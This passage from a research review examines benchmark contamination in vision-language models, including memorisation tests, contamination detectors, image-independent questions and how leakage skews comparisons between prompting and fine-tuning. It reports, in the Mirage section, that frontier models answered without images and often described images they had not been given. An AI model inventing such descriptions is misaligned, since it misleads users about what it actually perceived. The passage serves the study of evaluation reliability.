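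A single accidental exposure seems to matter much less than repeated training. Park and colleagues mixed another benchmark, RealWorldQA, into 665,000 general training examples and trained LLaVA once on the mixture. The contaminated model scored 51.8% on 440 of the benchmark's questions, compared with 52.1% for the clean model, but it scored lower than the clean model on the altered images (50.0% against 56.4%). This is one experiment with a small model, and larger models may memorise more from a single pass.

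The method works only if the answer depends on the image, and the researchers had to discard about two-fifths of the altered RealWorldQA items and two-thirds of the altered MMStar items.

Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, tested four contamination detectors and found only two informative. One searches for benchmark images among 1.85 million figures from medical papers. The other checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in a shuffled order. Xu recommends VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, as comparatively safe, but warns that images in SLAKE overlap with the published figures and that the text of a public copy of OmniMedVQA is contaminated.

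### Do models do worse on newer datasets?

Researchers can also compare scores on datasets released before and after a model's training data were collected. Li and Flanigan (2023) did this in *Task Contamination* for GPT-3 models and several open text models. After controlling for difficulty, they found that the models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models, with or without demonstrations, rarely did significantly better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

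If this were true of current vision-language models, most few-shot successes would be suspect. The first finding probably carries over, since developers now openly train on older benchmarks, but the second does not hold in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well on the MMLongBench tests that replace category names with numbers. It may have seen the photos before, but it had to learn the numbers from the prompt. The Princeton study of three-legged peacocks and similar images also found that demonstrations helped a lot on newly generated pictures.

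The age comparison has a weakness too. People often build new benchmarks because models have mastered the old ones, and the resulting difference in difficulty is hard to control for fully. However, Li and Flanigan found further evidence of contamination by inspecting training data and getting models to reproduce task examples.

### Questions that need no image

A model can also score well on a visual benchmark without having been trained on any of its items, if the answer can be worked out from the question's text alone. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported that many benchmark questions could be answered without their images. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), a text-only model could answer more than half of ScienceQA, which several comparisons of demonstrations and fine-tuning rely on.

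The researchers behind the first of these papers built MMStar in response, with 1,500 questions from six existing benchmarks that people had checked for dependence on the image. They also proposed two measures:

$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{image}} - S_{\text{no image}}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \max(0,\ S_{\text{no image}} - S_{\text{text model}})$$

The gain is how much the images improve the vision-language model's score. The leakage is how much higher the model scores without images than the text model it was built on. A positive leakage suggests that its multimodal training data included the questions.

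The problem persists. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and asked four frontier models the questions as if the images were still there. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average and often described images they had not been given. The table shows accuracy without and with images for three of the models, calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

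| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | 47.9 → 76.0% | 49.6 → 68.0% | 44.6 → 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9 → 65.5% | 49.2 → 65.9% | 37.9 → 77.8% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8 → 61.5% | 44.9 → 63.5% | 32.1 → 68.8% |

All nine scores without images are well above chance, even on MMMU-Pro, whose developers had filtered out questions that text models could solve. But the share of accuracy that models keep without images overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two-thirds of that by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues say that every model scored more without images than the images added, but by their own counts this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the two scientific benchmarks, where images added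 40 and 37 points.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without its image. This removed 74 to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks, but many of them may have been sound. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time. The filter also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below chance, on the remaining MicroVQA questions.

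Two further experiments suggest that models learn patterns specific to particular benchmarks. When Gemini 3 Pro was tested without images, telling it the benchmark's name raised its accuracy on both benchmarks tested. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Benchmark developers often use that kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of two open models, suggests that some answers come from patterns in the text and others from the model behaving as if it had seen an image. Rewriting the questions might fix only the text patterns.

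Asadi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a text-only model with 3 billion weights on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of its training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, the model beat every frontier multimodal model they tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A comparison of prompting with fine-tuning on this benchmark could therefore show a large advantage for fine-tuning even if the fine-tuned model had learned nothing about X-rays.

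### Which method does this favour?

Contamination can raise both prompted and fine-tuned scores, but rarely by the same amount. The table gives the likely effect when researchers test one model both ways. Most of the table is inference, because none of these studies measured the gap between prompting and fine-tuning with and without contamination.

| Problem | Prompted score | Fine-tuned score | Gap between them |
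|---|---|---|---|
| Test items in the general training data | Rises | Rises, but has less room to | Narrows |
| Training split in the general training data | Rises | Changes little | Narrows |
| Related datasets in the general training data | Rises somewhat | Changes little | Narrows somewhat |
| Same images in the benchmark's training and test splits | Changes little with random demonstrations | Rises | Widens |
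| Answers that follow from patterns in the questions | Rises somewhat | Rises more | Widens if fine-tuning starts out ahead |

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between the training and test splits of every dataset it examined, with overlap of up to 10% overall. Retrieval could also benefit from this overlap, because the most similar demonstration might show the same image as the query.

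When a paper compares a new prompted model with an older fine-tuned record, contamination usually favours prompting, because the new model is more likely to have been trained on the benchmark. Contamination also raises the zero-shot score, which makes demonstrations look less useful than they are. A contaminated model can therefore appear to match fine-tuning when prompted, yet learn nothing from the demonstrations.

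For models with undisclosed training data, including GPT and Gemini, outsiders can't tell how much of a score comes from earlier training on the benchmark. A large drop on altered images is good evidence that a model has memorised test items. But a model that trained on the training split may show no drop, because it may have learned a skill that works just as well on altered images. A low zero-shot score makes heavy training on the benchmark somewhat less likely. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, started low on EuroSAT, so it probably had not trained heavily on those satellite images in the same question format. Its large gain from demonstrations is therefore hard to attribute to memorised answers. Even a published data list may be incomplete, because many open models train on text that closed models generated, and outsiders don't know what those closed models were trained on.
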